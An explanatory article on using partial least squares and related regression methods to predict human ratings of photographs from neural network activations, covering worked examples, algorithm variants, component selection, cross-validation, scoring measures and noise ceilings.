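# Relating neural network activations to human ratings through latent-variable regression

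## Activations, ratings and the question of mechanism

Latent-variable regression is a family of statistical methods for predicting one measurement from a very large number of others. These methods combine the many measurements into a few weighted sums, called latent components, and predict from those sums alone. Researchers use them, along with some close relatives, to connect artificial neural networks with human judgement. They run images, videos or texts through a network, record the outputs of its internal units, and use these to predict how people rate the same items, for example how pleasant or beautiful a photograph is. The best-known method of the family is partial least squares (PLS), which began in economics and chemistry decades before researchers applied it to deep networks.

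Network activations often predict human ratings well, but it is much less clear what this shows. A network trained only to name objects has no preferences, yet its activations can predict which photographs people will find pleasant. The network and the people may reach their outputs in a similar way, or they may just respond to different features that tend to occur together in photographs.

The running example is a network trained to recognise objects. It processes 900 photographs, and people rate each one for pleasantness. The photographs and ratings come from *Introducing the Open Affective Standardized Image Set (OASIS)* (Kurdi, Lozano and Banaji, 2016). *The perceptual primacy of feeling* (Conwell, Graham and colleagues, 2025) used them to test 180 networks, 72 of which were trained to recognise objects.

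### From photographs to a table of numbers

A network of this kind consists of simple units in successive layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it (the first layer takes the pixels), multiplies each by a connection strength, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total, often one that turns negative totals into zero. The output is the unit's activation for a given photograph. Training adjusts the connection strengths until the last layer gives the right object name. The four image classifiers in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) learned from 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 object categories, and nothing in that training concerned pleasantness.

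To get the activations, researchers run each photograph through the trained network and record every unit's output. They then have to pick a layer. The 2017 study mostly used the final hidden layer, just before the object names. *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (2024) instead samples the network after every distinct computational step and counts each step as a layer, so the meaning of "every layer" can vary considerably between papers.

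VGG16, for example, is an older object-recognition network whose last hidden layer has 4,096 units. That layer's activations for the 900 photographs form a table with one row per photograph and one column per unit. (The first layer would give more than three million columns.) A separate column holds the 900 pleasantness ratings. The regression uses only these numbers and has no access to the photographs or the people who rated them.

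### What a mean rating averages away

The extra column holds mean ratings. Kurdi and colleagues recruited 822 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person rated 225 of the photographs on a seven-point scale, either for arousal (how strong a response the picture causes) or for valence (how positive or negative it is). Valence is the "pleasantness" of the running case. Each photograph received about 103 valence ratings, and the means ranged from 1.11 to 6.49, nearly the whole scale.

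Kurdi and colleagues also report that the valence ratings for the median photograph had a standard deviation of 1.09, so individual raters were commonly a full point away from the average. With 103 raters, the standard error of that average is still only about 0.11 of a point. A study can therefore have a very reliable target that describes few of its participants well. A photograph could have a mean of 4 because everyone was indifferent to it or because half the raters loved it and half hated it. Conwell and colleagues correlated each person's ratings with the average of everybody else's, and the typical correlation ranged from about 0.48 to 0.75 depending on the quality people were rating.

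Some of the disagreement hidden by mean ratings is systematic. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* collected beauty ratings for the same 900 photographs and found that the means were very consistent between halves of the sample. But women rated 12 of the 14 photographs of nude couples higher than men did, a difference the overall mean hides. Other disagreement comes from how people use the scale, since some raters are generous and some harsh. *Less is more*, which pairs network activations with ratings of enjoyment for about 5,000 images, standardises each participant's ratings before averaging them. This removes differences in generosity, but not differences in which pictures people like.

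The ratings may also reflect the event a photograph shows rather than how pleasant it is to look at. *Tracking two pleasures* gives the example of a photograph of a sinking ship, which gets a low valence because the event is bad, though its colours or composition may be pleasant. Kurdi and colleagues had tested two sets of instructions on 184 people beforehand, one about the image and one about the feeling it evoked, and found no significant difference. This is some reassurance about the wording, but both groups used a valence scale, and a question about beauty might have separated the look of the photograph from the event it shows.

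Averaging ratings matters to the question of mechanism because the mean combines judgements that people made individually. A network that predicts the mean perfectly might still not match any individual rater.

### More units than photographs

The obvious way to get from activations to ratings is ordinary linear regression, which gives every unit its own coefficient:

$$\hat{y}_i = b_0 + b_1 x_{i1} + b_2 x_{i2} + \dots + b_{4096}\, x_{i,4096}$$

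Here $x_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $j$ for photograph $i$, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted rating. The method chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings. With 900 photographs and 4,096 units, this fails because there are 900 equations and 4,097 unknowns. Unless some rows of the table duplicate or combine others, infinitely many sets of coefficients reduce the squared error to zero.

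A small example shows the problem. Suppose there are two photographs, three units and no constant $b_0$. A beach has activations (1, 0, 1) and a mean rating of 6, and a snake has activations (0, 1, 1) and a mean rating of 2. The coefficients (6, 2, 0), (4, 0, 2) and (0, −4, 6) all reproduce both ratings exactly. For a third photograph with activations (1, 1, 0), however, they predict ratings of 8, 4 and −4 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the two known ratings give no reason to prefer any of the three sets.

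If researchers randomly reassign the 900 ratings among the photographs, ordinary regression will fit them as perfectly as it fitted the real data. So when units outnumber photographs, a perfect fit is not evidence that the activations are related to the ratings. Some of the exact solutions may predict ratings of new photographs quite well, but to find out which, researchers need to test them on held-out items, which are photographs not used in the fitting.

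Ordinary regression can predict poorly even when the predictors don't outnumber the items, if many of the predictors rise and fall together. Wold, Ruhe and colleagues (1984), in *The Collinearity Problem in Linear Regression*, tried to predict the biological activity of 15 chemical compounds from eight measured properties. Ordinary regression had the smallest squared error on the compounds it was fitted to, 0.61, against 1.06 for PLS with two latent components. On compounds left out of the fitting, it had the largest error of all the methods compared, 3.16, against 2.06 for PLS. This is a mild case, since ordinary regression still did much better than guessing the average every time, which would have given an error of roughly 14.

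One fix is to discard some predictors. Another is ridge regression, which keeps them all but penalises large coefficients; on the same compounds it scored 2.11, practically level with PLS. A third, used by PLS, is to replace the predictors with a few latent components chosen for their covariance with the ratings. These fixes can also be combined. Conwell and colleagues compressed each layer into a smaller number of random weighted sums, without using the ratings, and then applied ridge regression. The best real version of the running case therefore uses a method closely related to PLS rather than PLS itself. This matters little for the argument about mechanism, because all these methods end in a weighted sum of activations, and the same doubts apply to it.

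### Where the method came from

According to *Commented Timeline*, a history of the PLS methods, Herman Wold, a Swedish econometrician at Uppsala, built the first procedures of this type in the mid-1960s. The procedures computed weighted sums of variables by repeating small least-squares regressions. Over the 1970s Wold extended them to networks of unobserved variables. He called the result "soft modelling" and meant it for complex situations in which data and prior knowledge are scarce.

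Wold (1983), in *Systems Analysis by Partial Least Squares*, traces the unobserved variables to Charles Spearman, who in 1904 explained people's scores on different mental tests by one general ability that no test measures directly. Spearman's factor was supposed to be a real feature of the person. PLS components are also called "latent", but each is a weighted sum of measured variables, and whether it corresponds to anything further is an open question in each case.

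Wold wrote that a modeller generally has to choose between maximum likelihood, which estimates a model's parameters most accurately, and his own least-squares approach, which gives the most accurate predictions. He thought PLS belonged in fields with plenty of data and little theory. That description also fits a table of 4,096 unexplained columns of activations, although he wasn't writing about neural networks.

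In the early 1980s his son Svante Wold, a chemist, and Harald Martens adapted the procedure to regression problems in chemistry. *Commented Timeline* describes them as keeping the computations but dropping the philosophy. Chemometrics, the statistical analysis of chemical data, had the problem PLS solves. An instrument that shines light through a sample may return absorption readings at thousands of wavelengths, with nearly identical readings at neighbouring wavelengths, while the laboratory may have only a few dozen samples of known composition. The table described above has the same structure, with units in place of wavelengths and photographs in place of samples.

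The use of human ratings as the target came from sensory science, where researchers relate physical or chemical measurements of a food to a tasting panel's scores. *Partial Least Square Regression* (Abdi, 2007) works through a toy example with five wines. It uses each wine's price, sugar, alcohol and acidity to predict experts' ratings of how likeable the wine is and how well it goes with meat or dessert. Two latent components account for 98% of the variance in the predictors and 85% of the variance in the ratings. Abdi interprets one component as price and the other as sugar. Both percentages describe the five wines used to fit the components, so they don't measure how well the model would predict ratings for a new wine.

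By then, Abdi notes, brain-imaging researchers had also taken up PLS. Neuroscientists later brought deep networks into this research with encoding models, which are regressions that predict brain responses from a network's activations. Success at predicting brain responses doesn't establish that activations can also predict human ratings.

The first comparisons of activations with human behaviour used similarity ratings. *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations* (2016) collected 71,400 ratings of how alike two animal photographs are, ten for each of 7,140 pairs. The researchers multiplied each pair's activations unit by unit, summed the products, and correlated these sums with the ratings. The 2017 study extended the data to six categories of image and 428,400 ratings. Both studies compared relations between pictures. Predicting a rating of each picture, as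 in the running case, instead requires one direction through the activations along which pleasantness increases.

### Three claims and three views

Conwell and colleagues predicted each photograph's rating from a regression fitted to the other photographs. For pleasantness, the predictions from the 72 object-recognition networks had an average correlation of 0.66 with the actual mean ratings. A correlation like that could be used to support at least three claims, some much stronger than others.

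The weakest claim is that the activations predict the ratings, meaning that the two are statistically associated in a given set of photographs. Researchers can test this directly on held-out items.

Predicting ratings from activations doesn't establish the stronger claim that the activations contain the information people use. If the pleasant photographs in the set were mostly taken in sunshine and the unpleasant ones mostly indoors, a regression could do well on brightness alone, even though the raters were responding to the puppy or the wound. The claim is also trivially true of the image file in one sense. A colour photograph of 500 by 400 pixels is a list of 600,000 numbers, and those numbers contain all the information the raters got from the picture. A network's layer can differ from the file by holding that information in a form that a plain weighted sum can recover.

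The strongest claim is that the network and the person share a mechanism, meaning that they reach the judgement from the same features by similar computations. This could be false even if a layer contains all the relevant information. The network might distinguish snakes from ropes by skin texture while people use shape, or a person's rating might depend on a memory or a faster pulse that has no counterpart in the network.

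Researchers disagree about what a good prediction shows about mechanism. Some treat a network that predicts human judgements well as a candidate mechanism, a working hypothesis about how people make those judgements, and consider a better predictor a better candidate. Others take good prediction to show what information is enough for the judgement. Conwell and colleagues write this way when they call the computations of purely visual networks sufficient to explain most of the explainable variance in the ratings, meaning the variance left after allowing for unreliable ratings. Still others hold that prediction leaves the mechanism open, because systems that work in quite different ways can produce the same predictions.

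## How partial least squares links activations to ratings

All three views are ways to interpret a fitted prediction, so it helps to see how PLS produces one. The arithmetic for two units and four photographs is simple enough to do by hand, and the steps are the same for a real layer with thousands of units.

Suppose the four photographs have mean ratings of 6, 5, 3 and 2. Unit A's activations for them are 7, 1, 7 and 1, and unit B's are 3, 3, 1 and 1. PLS first centres each column by subtracting the column's average from every number in it. The averages are 4 for A, 2 for B and 4 for the ratings.

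| Photograph | A | B | Rating | A, centred | B, centred | Rating, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | −1 | −2 |

After centring, the method models only how far each photograph's rating is above or below average. The averages then determine the constant in the prediction equation.

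### The first component

Each unit now gets a weight. To find it, multiply the unit's centred activation for each photograph by that photograph's centred rating, and add up the products. For A this gives 6 − 3 − 3 + 6 = 6, and for B it gives 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6. If $X$ is the table of centred activations and $y$ the column of centred ratings, the weights for all units at once are

$$w \propto X^{\top}y$$

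Only the proportions matter, so the weights here can be (1, 1). Software usually rescales them so that their squares add up to one, which doesn't affect the predictions.

This rule follows from what PLS maximises. *The Degrees of Freedom of Partial Least Squares Regression* (2010) describes the first latent component as the weighted sum of activations that has the largest squared covariance with the ratings, for weights of a fixed length. Without the fixed length, doubling every weight would double the covariance, so there would be no maximum. The covariance of $Xw$ with $y$ is $w^{\top}X^{\top}y$ divided by the number of photographs minus one. For a fixed length of $w$, this dot product is largest when $w$ points in the same direction as $X^{\top}y$.

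A unit can get a large weight because it correlates strongly with the ratings or simply because its activations vary a lot. Unit A correlates with the ratings at only 0.32, compared with 0.95 for unit B, but A's activations vary three times as widely, so the two units get equal weights.

The component score of each photograph is its weighted sum of centred activations. With weights of (1, 1), the scores are 4, −2, 2 and −4. PLS then runs an ordinary regression of the ratings on this single column:

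$$b_1=\frac{t_1^{\top}y}{t_1^{\top}t_1}=\frac{12}{40}=0.3$$

Here $t_1$ is the column of scores. Multiplying the scores by 0.3 and adding back the average rating of 4 gives predictions of 5.2, 3.4, 4.6 and 2.8. The centred ratings have a sum of squares of 10 and the predictions account for 3.6 of it, so one PLS component explains 36% of the variance in the ratings. The predictions put the middle two photographs in the wrong order.

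### The second component

To get a second component, PLS removes from the activations what the first component accounts for, a step called deflation. It regresses each unit's activations on the first component's scores and keeps the residuals. The slopes of these regressions, called loadings, are 36/40 = 0.9 for A and 4/40 = 0.1 for B. Subtracting 0.9 times the scores from A leaves (−0.6, −1.2, 1.2, 0.6), and subtracting 0.1 times the scores from B leaves (0.6, 1.2, −1.2, −0.6). Subtracting the first component's prediction from the ratings leaves (0.8, 1.6, −1.6, −0.8).

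The second component comes from repeating the same steps on what is left. Multiplying and adding gives −4.8 for A and 4.8 for B, so the new weights are (−1, 1). The new scores are 1.2, 2.4, −2.4 and −1.2, and the regression coefficient is 9.6/14.4, or two thirds. Multiplying the scores by two thirds gives exactly the part of the ratings that was still unexplained, so the two components together explain 100% of the variation in the ratings.

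Deflation makes each new component uncorrelated with the earlier ones, as *Relation between PLS and OLS regression in terms of the eigenvalue distribution* (2023) points out. The contributions therefore add up, 36% and then 64%. Subtracting anything from the ratings is also optional, because the leftover activations have no covariance with the first component, so multiplying them by the original ratings gives the same −4.8 and 4.8. Some versions subtract from both tables anyway, including the one in *Kernel partial least squares regression for functional nonlinear models* (2023).

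The second set of weights is easy to misread, because it applies to the leftover activations. Rewritten for the original centred activations, the second component is −0.2 times A plus 1.8 times B, which looks very different from (−1, 1). *Penalized Partial Least Squares Based on B-Splines Transformations* calls the first kind "pseudo" weight vectors for this reason. Adding up both components gives the final coefficients:

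$$0.3\,(A+B)+\tfrac{2}{3}\,(-0.2A+1.8B)=\tfrac{1}{6}A+\tfrac{3}{2}B$$

The two units had equal weights in the first component, but B's final coefficient is nine times A's. In terms of the raw activations $a$ and $b$, the predicted rating is $\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{6}a+\tfrac{3}{2}b$, which gives 6, 5, 3 and 2 exactly.

To predict the rating of a fifth photograph, researchers put its activations into the same formula, which still uses the averages of the original four. If the activations are 4 and 3, the predicted rating is 5.5 with two components and 4.3 with one. That difference is large on a seven-point scale, and it comes entirely from the number of components the researcher chooses.

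Papers use the terms "weight" and "loading" inconsistently. *A non-asymptotic analysis of the single component PLS regression* (2023) labels the step that computes the weights "loadings computation", and *KF-PLS* (2023) calls its weight matrix "x-side loadings". In the example, the weights are equal but the loadings are 0.9 and 0.1, so anyone reading a published list needs to check which of the two it contains.

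### Several rating scales at once

People often rate the same photographs on more than one scale, such as pleasantness and arousal. Researchers can fit a separate PLS model for each scale, or put all the ratings into one table $Y$ and fit them together. The joint version weights both the activations and the rating scales, choosing the weights so that the weighted sum of activations and the weighted sum of ratings have the largest possible covariance. Polson, Sokolov and Xu (2021) explain in *Deep Learning Partial Least Squares* that both sets of weights come from a singular value decomposition of $X^{\top}Y$, a standard routine that splits a table into pairs of directions and ranks the pairs by strength.

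The oldest way to compute this is NIPALS (nonlinear iterative partial least squares). Despite the word "nonlinear" in its name, the prediction it produces is a weighted sum of activations. According to *Jointly Sparse Global SIMPLS Regression* (2014), Herman Wold first proposed it as another way to do principal component analysis. The algorithm starts by treating one rating scale as the only one and computes weights and component scores as above. It then multiplies these scores by each rating scale to get a weight for that scale, combines the scales into one rating, and uses that rating to recompute the units' weights. It repeats this cycle until the weights stop changing.

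Suppose the four photographs also have arousal ratings, with centred values of 1, 1, −1 and −1. These follow unit B exactly and have no covariance with A. NIPALS starts here from the pleasantness ratings alone, which give A and B equal weights. After one cycle, B's weight is 1.222 times A's, then 1.244 and 1.246, and it settles at about 1.247. Adding the arousal scale has therefore changed the component used to predict pleasantness. The worked example needed no cycles because it had only one scale, so NIPALS had no scales to combine.

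SIMPLS, which Sijmen de Jong published in 1993, deflates the much smaller table of covariances between units and ratings instead of repeatedly rewriting the activations. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) describes how SIMPLS takes the first pair of weight vectors from the table's singular value decomposition, computes the loadings of the resulting component, and removes the direction of those loadings from the table. It then decomposes what remains. In the example, the covariance table starts as (6, 6) and the loadings are (0.9, 0.1). Removing that direction leaves roughly (−0.59, 5.27), a ratio of −1 to 9. These are the second component's weights on the original activations, so they need no conversion.

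*KF-PLS* reports that SIMPLS is faster than NIPALS and needs less memory. That could matter for the running case, where the table for one VGG16 layer has about 3.7 million entries and NIPALS rewrites all of them after every component. The two algorithms give identical predictions for one rating scale, but their predictions for several scales can differ slightly from the second component on, so a paper that fits scales jointly should state which algorithm it used.

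Each column of $Y$ can also hold one person's ratings. Polson and colleagues reanalyse a data set in which 96 judges rated how much they liked several orange juices, with 16 measured characteristics of each juice as predictors. The model predicts each judge's ratings separately instead of averaging across judges. The same approach could work for photographs if enough people rated all of them. It probably wouldn't improve accuracy much, since Polson and colleagues note that fitting several outcomes jointly does not do dramatically better than fitting each one alone.

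### What the neighbouring methods maximise

Principal component regression also replaces the units with a few weighted sums, but it chooses them without using the ratings. Its first component is the weighted sum with the largest variance. In the example, this is unit A alone, because A varies more than B and the two are uncorrelated. A explains only 10% of the variance in the ratings, while the first PLS component explains 36%. With two components, both methods explain 100%, because any weighted sum of the two units can also be written as a weighted sum of the two components.

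Canonical correlation analysis, at the other extreme, finds the weighted sum that correlates most highly with the ratings, however little that sum varies. With one rating scale, this is the same as ordinary regression, so the weights are in the ratio 1 to 9 and the correlation is perfect. The table compares the first component of each method, with all weights rescaled to the same length.

| Method | What it maximises | Weights on A and B | Variance of component | Correlation with ratings | Covariance with ratings |
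|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component regression | Variance | 1 : 0 | 12.0 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| PLS | Covariance | 1 : 1 | 6.7 | 0.60 | 2.83 |
| Canonical correlation | Correlation | 1 : 9 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.21 |

A squared covariance is the squared correlation multiplied by the two variances. The variance of the ratings is fixed, so PLS balances a component's correlation with the ratings against the component's own variance. Descriptions of the method sometimes leave out the variance. *Estimation of projection operators with Gaussian noise* (2026), for example, describes PLS components as those "most correlated" with the outcome, but finding those is the aim of canonical correlation.

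The distinction matters when units outnumber photographs. With 900 photographs and 4,096 units, canonical correlation can nearly always find a perfect correlation, for the same reason that ordinary regression can fit shuffled ratings. Researchers have to compress the activations or add a penalty before using it. PLS with few components is less prone to this overfitting, because a direction that barely varies contributes little covariance even if it happens to correlate with the ratings.

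The weakness of principal component regression is that the largest differences among activations may be unrelated to what people were rating. In *Distinct attentional characteristics of neurons with visual feature coding*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) passed pictures of faces, houses, flowers and hands through VGG16. The first principal component of the activations ran from inanimate to animate. That component might not predict how much people like the pictures, since they may like flowers as much as faces. PLS would give that direction a small weight if it had little covariance with the ratings, whereas principal component regression would still put it first.

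Ridge regression has no components to choose. Its penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients. Because A and B are uncorrelated, the ridge coefficients in the example are $6/(36+\lambda)$ and $6/(4+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 4$, they are 0.15 and 0.75. Ridge always shrinks the low-variance direction more, and here it keeps 90% of A's ordinary coefficient and 50% of B's.

With one component, PLS gives both A and B a coefficient of 0.3, which is 180% of A's ordinary coefficient and 20% of B's. So PLS can inflate a coefficient as well as shrink it. Polson and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Ildiko Frank and Jerome Friedman, highlight this as a difference from ridge and principal component regression. The amount of shrinkage in PLS also depends on the ratings, whereas in the other two methods it depends only on the activations once the penalty or the number of components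 is fixed.

PLS correlation is closely related to PLS regression and decomposes the same table of covariances, but researchers use it to describe which patterns go together rather than to predict new items. Mohammadi, Van De Ville and Vuilleumier (2023), in *Brain networks subserving functional core processes of emotions identified with componential modeling*, used it on brain scans of 20 people watching 40 film clips. The same people later rated 119 moments from the clips on 32 features, such as whether an event felt sudden or made them feel good. The researchers tested each shared pattern by shuffling the data 1,000 times and checked its stability by repeating the analysis on random groups of 14 participants. The study involved no artificial network, so it isn't evidence about predicting ratings from network activations.

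### When the choice of method matters

Polson and colleagues note that ridge, principal component regression and PLS tend to perform similarly when the predictors are highly correlated, because all three shrink heavily along the directions in which the predictors hardly vary. The chemical compounds in the previous section fit this pattern, since PLS and ridge performed almost equally well on them. The units of a network layer are usually correlated too, so a result about ratings should hold under all three methods, and one that doesn't deserves some suspicion.

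The choice matters more when the ratings depend on a direction along which the activations vary little, as with unit B. Then the first few principal components can miss the relevant information entirely, and PLS with one component recovers only part of it.

The scaling of the units can matter as much as the choice of method. If a researcher first divides each unit's activations by their standard deviation, A and B have equal variance. The PLS weights for A and B are then in the ratio 1 to 3, because A's larger variation no longer offsets B's higher correlation. With these weights, the component scores are exactly proportional to the ratings, so a single PLS component explains 100% of the variance in the ratings instead of 36%. Principal component analysis no longer has a well-defined first component, because the activations vary equally in every direction.

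It isn't obvious whether to rescale a neural network's activations so that every unit has the same variance. A unit's range of activation partly reflects how strongly later layers can respond to it, which is a reason not to rescale. But without rescaling, a few units with a very wide range could dominate every component. With rescaling, a unit that is active for only one of 900 photographs ends up with as much variance as any other. Researchers should therefore report whether they rescaled the activations.

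None of these three methods changes its predictions when the activations are rotated, that is, when the 4,096 units are replaced with 4,096 mixtures of them that preserve all distances between photographs. A good PLS prediction therefore can't show that the individual units are the features that matter, because PLS would predict equally well from any such set of mixtures. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring a shared mechanism from a good prediction.

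### How many components

In the worked example, more components are always better because the ratings contain no noise. Real mean ratings contain noise, and the regression can fit more of it with each added component. With 900 photographs, PLS can extract at most 899 components. Using all of them, it fits every rating exactly, as ordinary regression does.

The number of components also understates how flexible PLS is. In the rescaled version of the example, the four ratings can be assigned to the photographs in 24 possible orders. Averaged over all 24, a component fixed without reference to the ratings, such as unit A alone, explains a third of the variance. One PLS component explains two thirds, the same as an ordinary regression on both units, because its weights adapt to each order. *Estimation of projection operators with Gaussian noise* notes more generally that PLS uses the noisy outcome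 to estimate the directions it predicts from, so those directions are themselves random. A high percentage of explained variance in the fitted photographs is therefore weaker evidence of a link between activations and ratings when it comes from PLS than when it comes from principal component regression with the same number of components.

PLS usually needs fewer components than principal component regression. Polson and colleagues estimate that it needs about half as many for the same overall shrinkage. With the same number of components, PLS has less bias but more variance, so its predictions are less distorted on average but change more from one sample of photographs to another.

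The standard way to choose the number of components is cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model on some of the items and scores each candidate number on the rest. Another way is to plot the strength of successive components and stop where the curve flattens. Polson and colleagues concluded from such a plot that three components explain almost all the variation in the orange juice data. The plot is quick to make, but it comes from the same data as the fit, so it can't show whether the third component would improve predictions for a new juice. Some researchers fix the number in advance.

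### Three or ten components for rats

One of the clearest uses of PLS to link activations with behaviour is a study of rats. In *Using deep neural networks to evaluate object vision tasks in rats*, Vinken and Op de Beeck (2021) asked how much visual processing rats need to do well on object recognition tasks. They took networks that other researchers had trained to classify images or videos, and used each layer's activations in a PLS regression to predict how often rats chose correctly for each stimulus. The study used no human ratings; its target was the rats' average accuracy after a logit transformation, which stretches out percentages near 0 and 100.

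In the first experiment, six rats learned to tell two objects apart at 14 combinations of size and rotation and were then tested on 40 new combinations. Vinken and Op de Beeck fitted PLS with three components on only the training combinations and predicted performance on the new ones. The first layer of the networks explained roughly 35 to 50% of the variance, and later convolutional layers (which apply the same small filters across the whole image) explained more than 80%.

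In a separate test on the same objects, the researchers trained a simple classifier to do the rats' task. It was nearly perfect on the new combinations when given the first layer's activations, and 89% accurate when given raw pixels. Matching the rats' overall success therefore required almost no processing, considerably less than matching the pattern of which combinations they found hard.

The other two experiments used ten components. In one, rats had to distinguish a reference object from 11 others at various sizes, and the first layer alone explained about 85% of the variance in their performance. This was true of both good and poor performers, with a separate regression for each group. The earlier study of these animals had attributed the better rats' performance to a more advanced analysis of shape. Vinken and Op de Beeck showed that the two groups might instead be weighting the same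 simple features differently. In the last experiment, rats picked out videos of other rats, and the middle layers explained around 40 to 50% of the variance on new videos when the alternative was another natural video.

As a control, Vinken and Op de Beeck repeated the analyses with AlexNet, one of the image classifiers, after setting its connection strengths at random. The untrained network reproduced the main results for both experiments with rendered objects, but not for the natural videos. Good prediction for the rendered objects therefore did not depend on the network having learned to recognise anything. The researchers say they don't claim that these networks are optimal models of the rat's visual system.

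They don't explain why they used three components in one experiment and ten in the others. Three seems sensible for such a small set of training combinations, but without results for other settings it is hard to know how much the percentages depend on the number of components. Testing on new stimuli does protect against the most obvious problem, overfitting, since a model with too many components would generally predict new stimuli worse.

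### Settings borrowed from brain research

Most other published choices for the number of components come from encoding models, which predict brain responses. Zhang and colleagues used four components per layer to predict the activity of neurons in macaques, and state that these explained at least 60% of the variance. Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *A neuronal code for object representation and memory*, recorded from neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus and used ten components, chosen by cross-validation to minimise prediction error. Other encoding models have used 20, 25 or 40. Neither these studies nor the rat study examined human ratings.

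There is little reason to carry any of these numbers over to ratings, because the best number of components depends on how many items there are, how noisy the target is and how the researchers prepared the activations. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, averaged each VGG16 feature over the whole image, which left 512 columns. A single neuron's response in a fraction of a second is also likely to be far noisier than the average of 100 people's ratings, and a less noisy target can usually support more components. For the 900 photographs, a researcher would do better to choose the number by cross-validation within the photographs used for fitting, and to report how the predictions change with a few more or fewer components.

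## How predictive validity is measured

Predictive validity is how well a fitted model predicts ratings that were not used to fit it. Researchers can use cross-validation both to choose the number of components and to estimate how well the resulting model will predict ratings of new photographs, but they should use different held-out photographs for each purpose. The setting that scores best on one set of photographs does so partly by luck, so its score on that set tends to be too high. Measuring predictive validity therefore requires photographs that did not influence any of the researcher's choices.

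### Splitting the photographs twice

Nested cross-validation solves this with two rounds of splitting. In the running example, a researcher could divide the 900 photographs at random into ten groups of 90 and set one group aside for testing. The researcher then splits the other 810, the training photographs, again into nine groups of 90. For each of VGG16's 16 layers and each number of PLS components from 1 to 20, the researcher fits a model to eight of the nine groups, predicts the ratings in the ninth, and repeats this until each group has been predicted once. The researcher picks the combination of layer and component number with the smallest total error, refits that model to all 810 training photographs, and uses it once to predict the ratings of the 90 test photographs.

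The procedure then repeats with a different 90 photographs set aside. After ten rounds, every photograph has a prediction from a model chosen and fitted without its rating. The selected combination may differ between rounds, so the final score applies to the whole procedure of choosing and fitting rather than to one equation.

The averages used for centring and the standard deviations used for any rescaling should also come only from the training photographs. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) follow this rule for the encoding models that predict brain responses in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. Conwell and colleagues standardised all 900 ratings before leaving any photograph out, so each held-out rating slightly affected the average and standard deviation used to predict it. This hardly matters with 900 photographs but might with 30.

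They also used a simpler design, with a single round of splitting that left out one photograph at a time. They set the ridge penalty using AlexNet and then excluded AlexNet from the main analysis, which keeps that choice mostly separate from the results. They did not choose the layer separately, a problem discussed below under leakage.

### Why correlation and R² can disagree

Once every photograph has a prediction, the researcher has to score the predictions. The usual choices are the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, and R² on held-out items, which Hadidi and colleagues define as

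$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y}_{\text{train}})^2}$$

Here $\bar{y}_{\text{train}}$ is the average rating of the training photographs. An R² of 0 means the model did no better than giving every photograph that average, and a negative R² means it did worse.

Correlation is unaffected when predictions are all too high by the same amount or too close together, but both errors lower R². Suppose four held-out photographs have ratings of 6, 5, 3 and 2, and the training average is 4. Predictions of 4.4, 4.2, 3.8 and 3.6 correlate perfectly with the ratings, and so do predictions of 9, 8, 6 and 5. But R² is 0.36 for the first set and −2.6 for the second.

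Squaring a cross-validated correlation therefore doesn't give R², as *Resting-State Functional Brain Connectivity Best Predicts the Personality Dimension of Openness* points out. It gives the R² the model would have if its predictions were first shifted and rescaled to fit the test ratings as well as possible. The main "explained variance" figures in Conwell and colleagues are squared correlations of this kind, although their supplement also gives a more standard score.

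Correlation can also mislead in the other direction. A model that always predicts the average of its training ratings is useless, but testing it by leaving out one photograph at a time produces a perfect negative correlation. With the four ratings above, the model predicts 3.33 when the 6 is left out and 4.67 when the 2 is left out. The predictions rise as the ratings fall, so the correlation is −1, while R² is 0. A strongly negative cross-validated correlation may therefore just mean that the activations did not help predict the ratings.

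Correlation is adequate for predicting which photographs people like more, and it has the advantage that it is unaffected by how much ridge or PLS shrinks the predictions. A claim to predict the ratings themselves requires R², as does dividing the explained variance between competing predictors. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) preferred R² for the second reason in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* A study can easily report both measures.

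### Comparing the score with chance

A permutation test checks whether a score could be due to chance. The researcher randomly reassigns the 900 ratings among the photographs, reruns the entire procedure, and records the score. Doing this 1,000 times shows what scores to expect when activations and ratings are unrelated. If none of the shuffled scores reaches the real one, the p-value is 1 in 1,001, because the real arrangement is counted along with the 1,000 shuffles. *Emotion regulation success involves systematic gradient-based reconfigurations of large-scale activation patterns*, a brain-imaging study, used 5,000 shuffles and then tested its model again on a separate sample of people.

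Each shuffled run has to repeat the choice of layer and number of components. If the real score is the best of 320 combinations but each shuffled score comes from a single fixed combination, the comparison is biased toward the real score.

A permutation test is easy to pass with a large set of photographs. With 900 of them, chance correlations have a standard deviation of only about 0.03, so a correlation of 0.15 would pass easily even though its square is about 2%. The test adds little to a result like the average correlation of 0.66 that Conwell and colleagues found for pleasantness. It is more useful with 40 items, where the standard deviation is about 0.16.

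### The noise ceiling

The mean ratings contain error, so even a perfect model couldn't reach a correlation of 1. The highest correlation any model could reach is called the noise ceiling. To estimate it, researchers randomly split the raters into two halves, average the ratings within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across photographs.

Suppose each photograph has a true mean rating, the one it would get from an endless supply of similar raters. The mean from half the raters is this true value plus some error. Let $V$ be the variance of the true values across photographs and $E$ the variance of the errors. The two halves have the true values in common but not the errors, so the correlation between them is

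$$r_{\text{half}}=\frac{V}{V+E}$$

The full mean is the average of the two halves. Averaging doesn't change the true values, but it halves the error variance. The reliability of the full mean, which is the share of its variance that comes from the true values, is therefore

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{V}{V+E/2}=\frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1+r_{\text{half}}}$$

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. The last step divides the numerator and denominator by $V+E$. If a model predicted the true values exactly, its correlation with the observed means would be the square root of the reliability.

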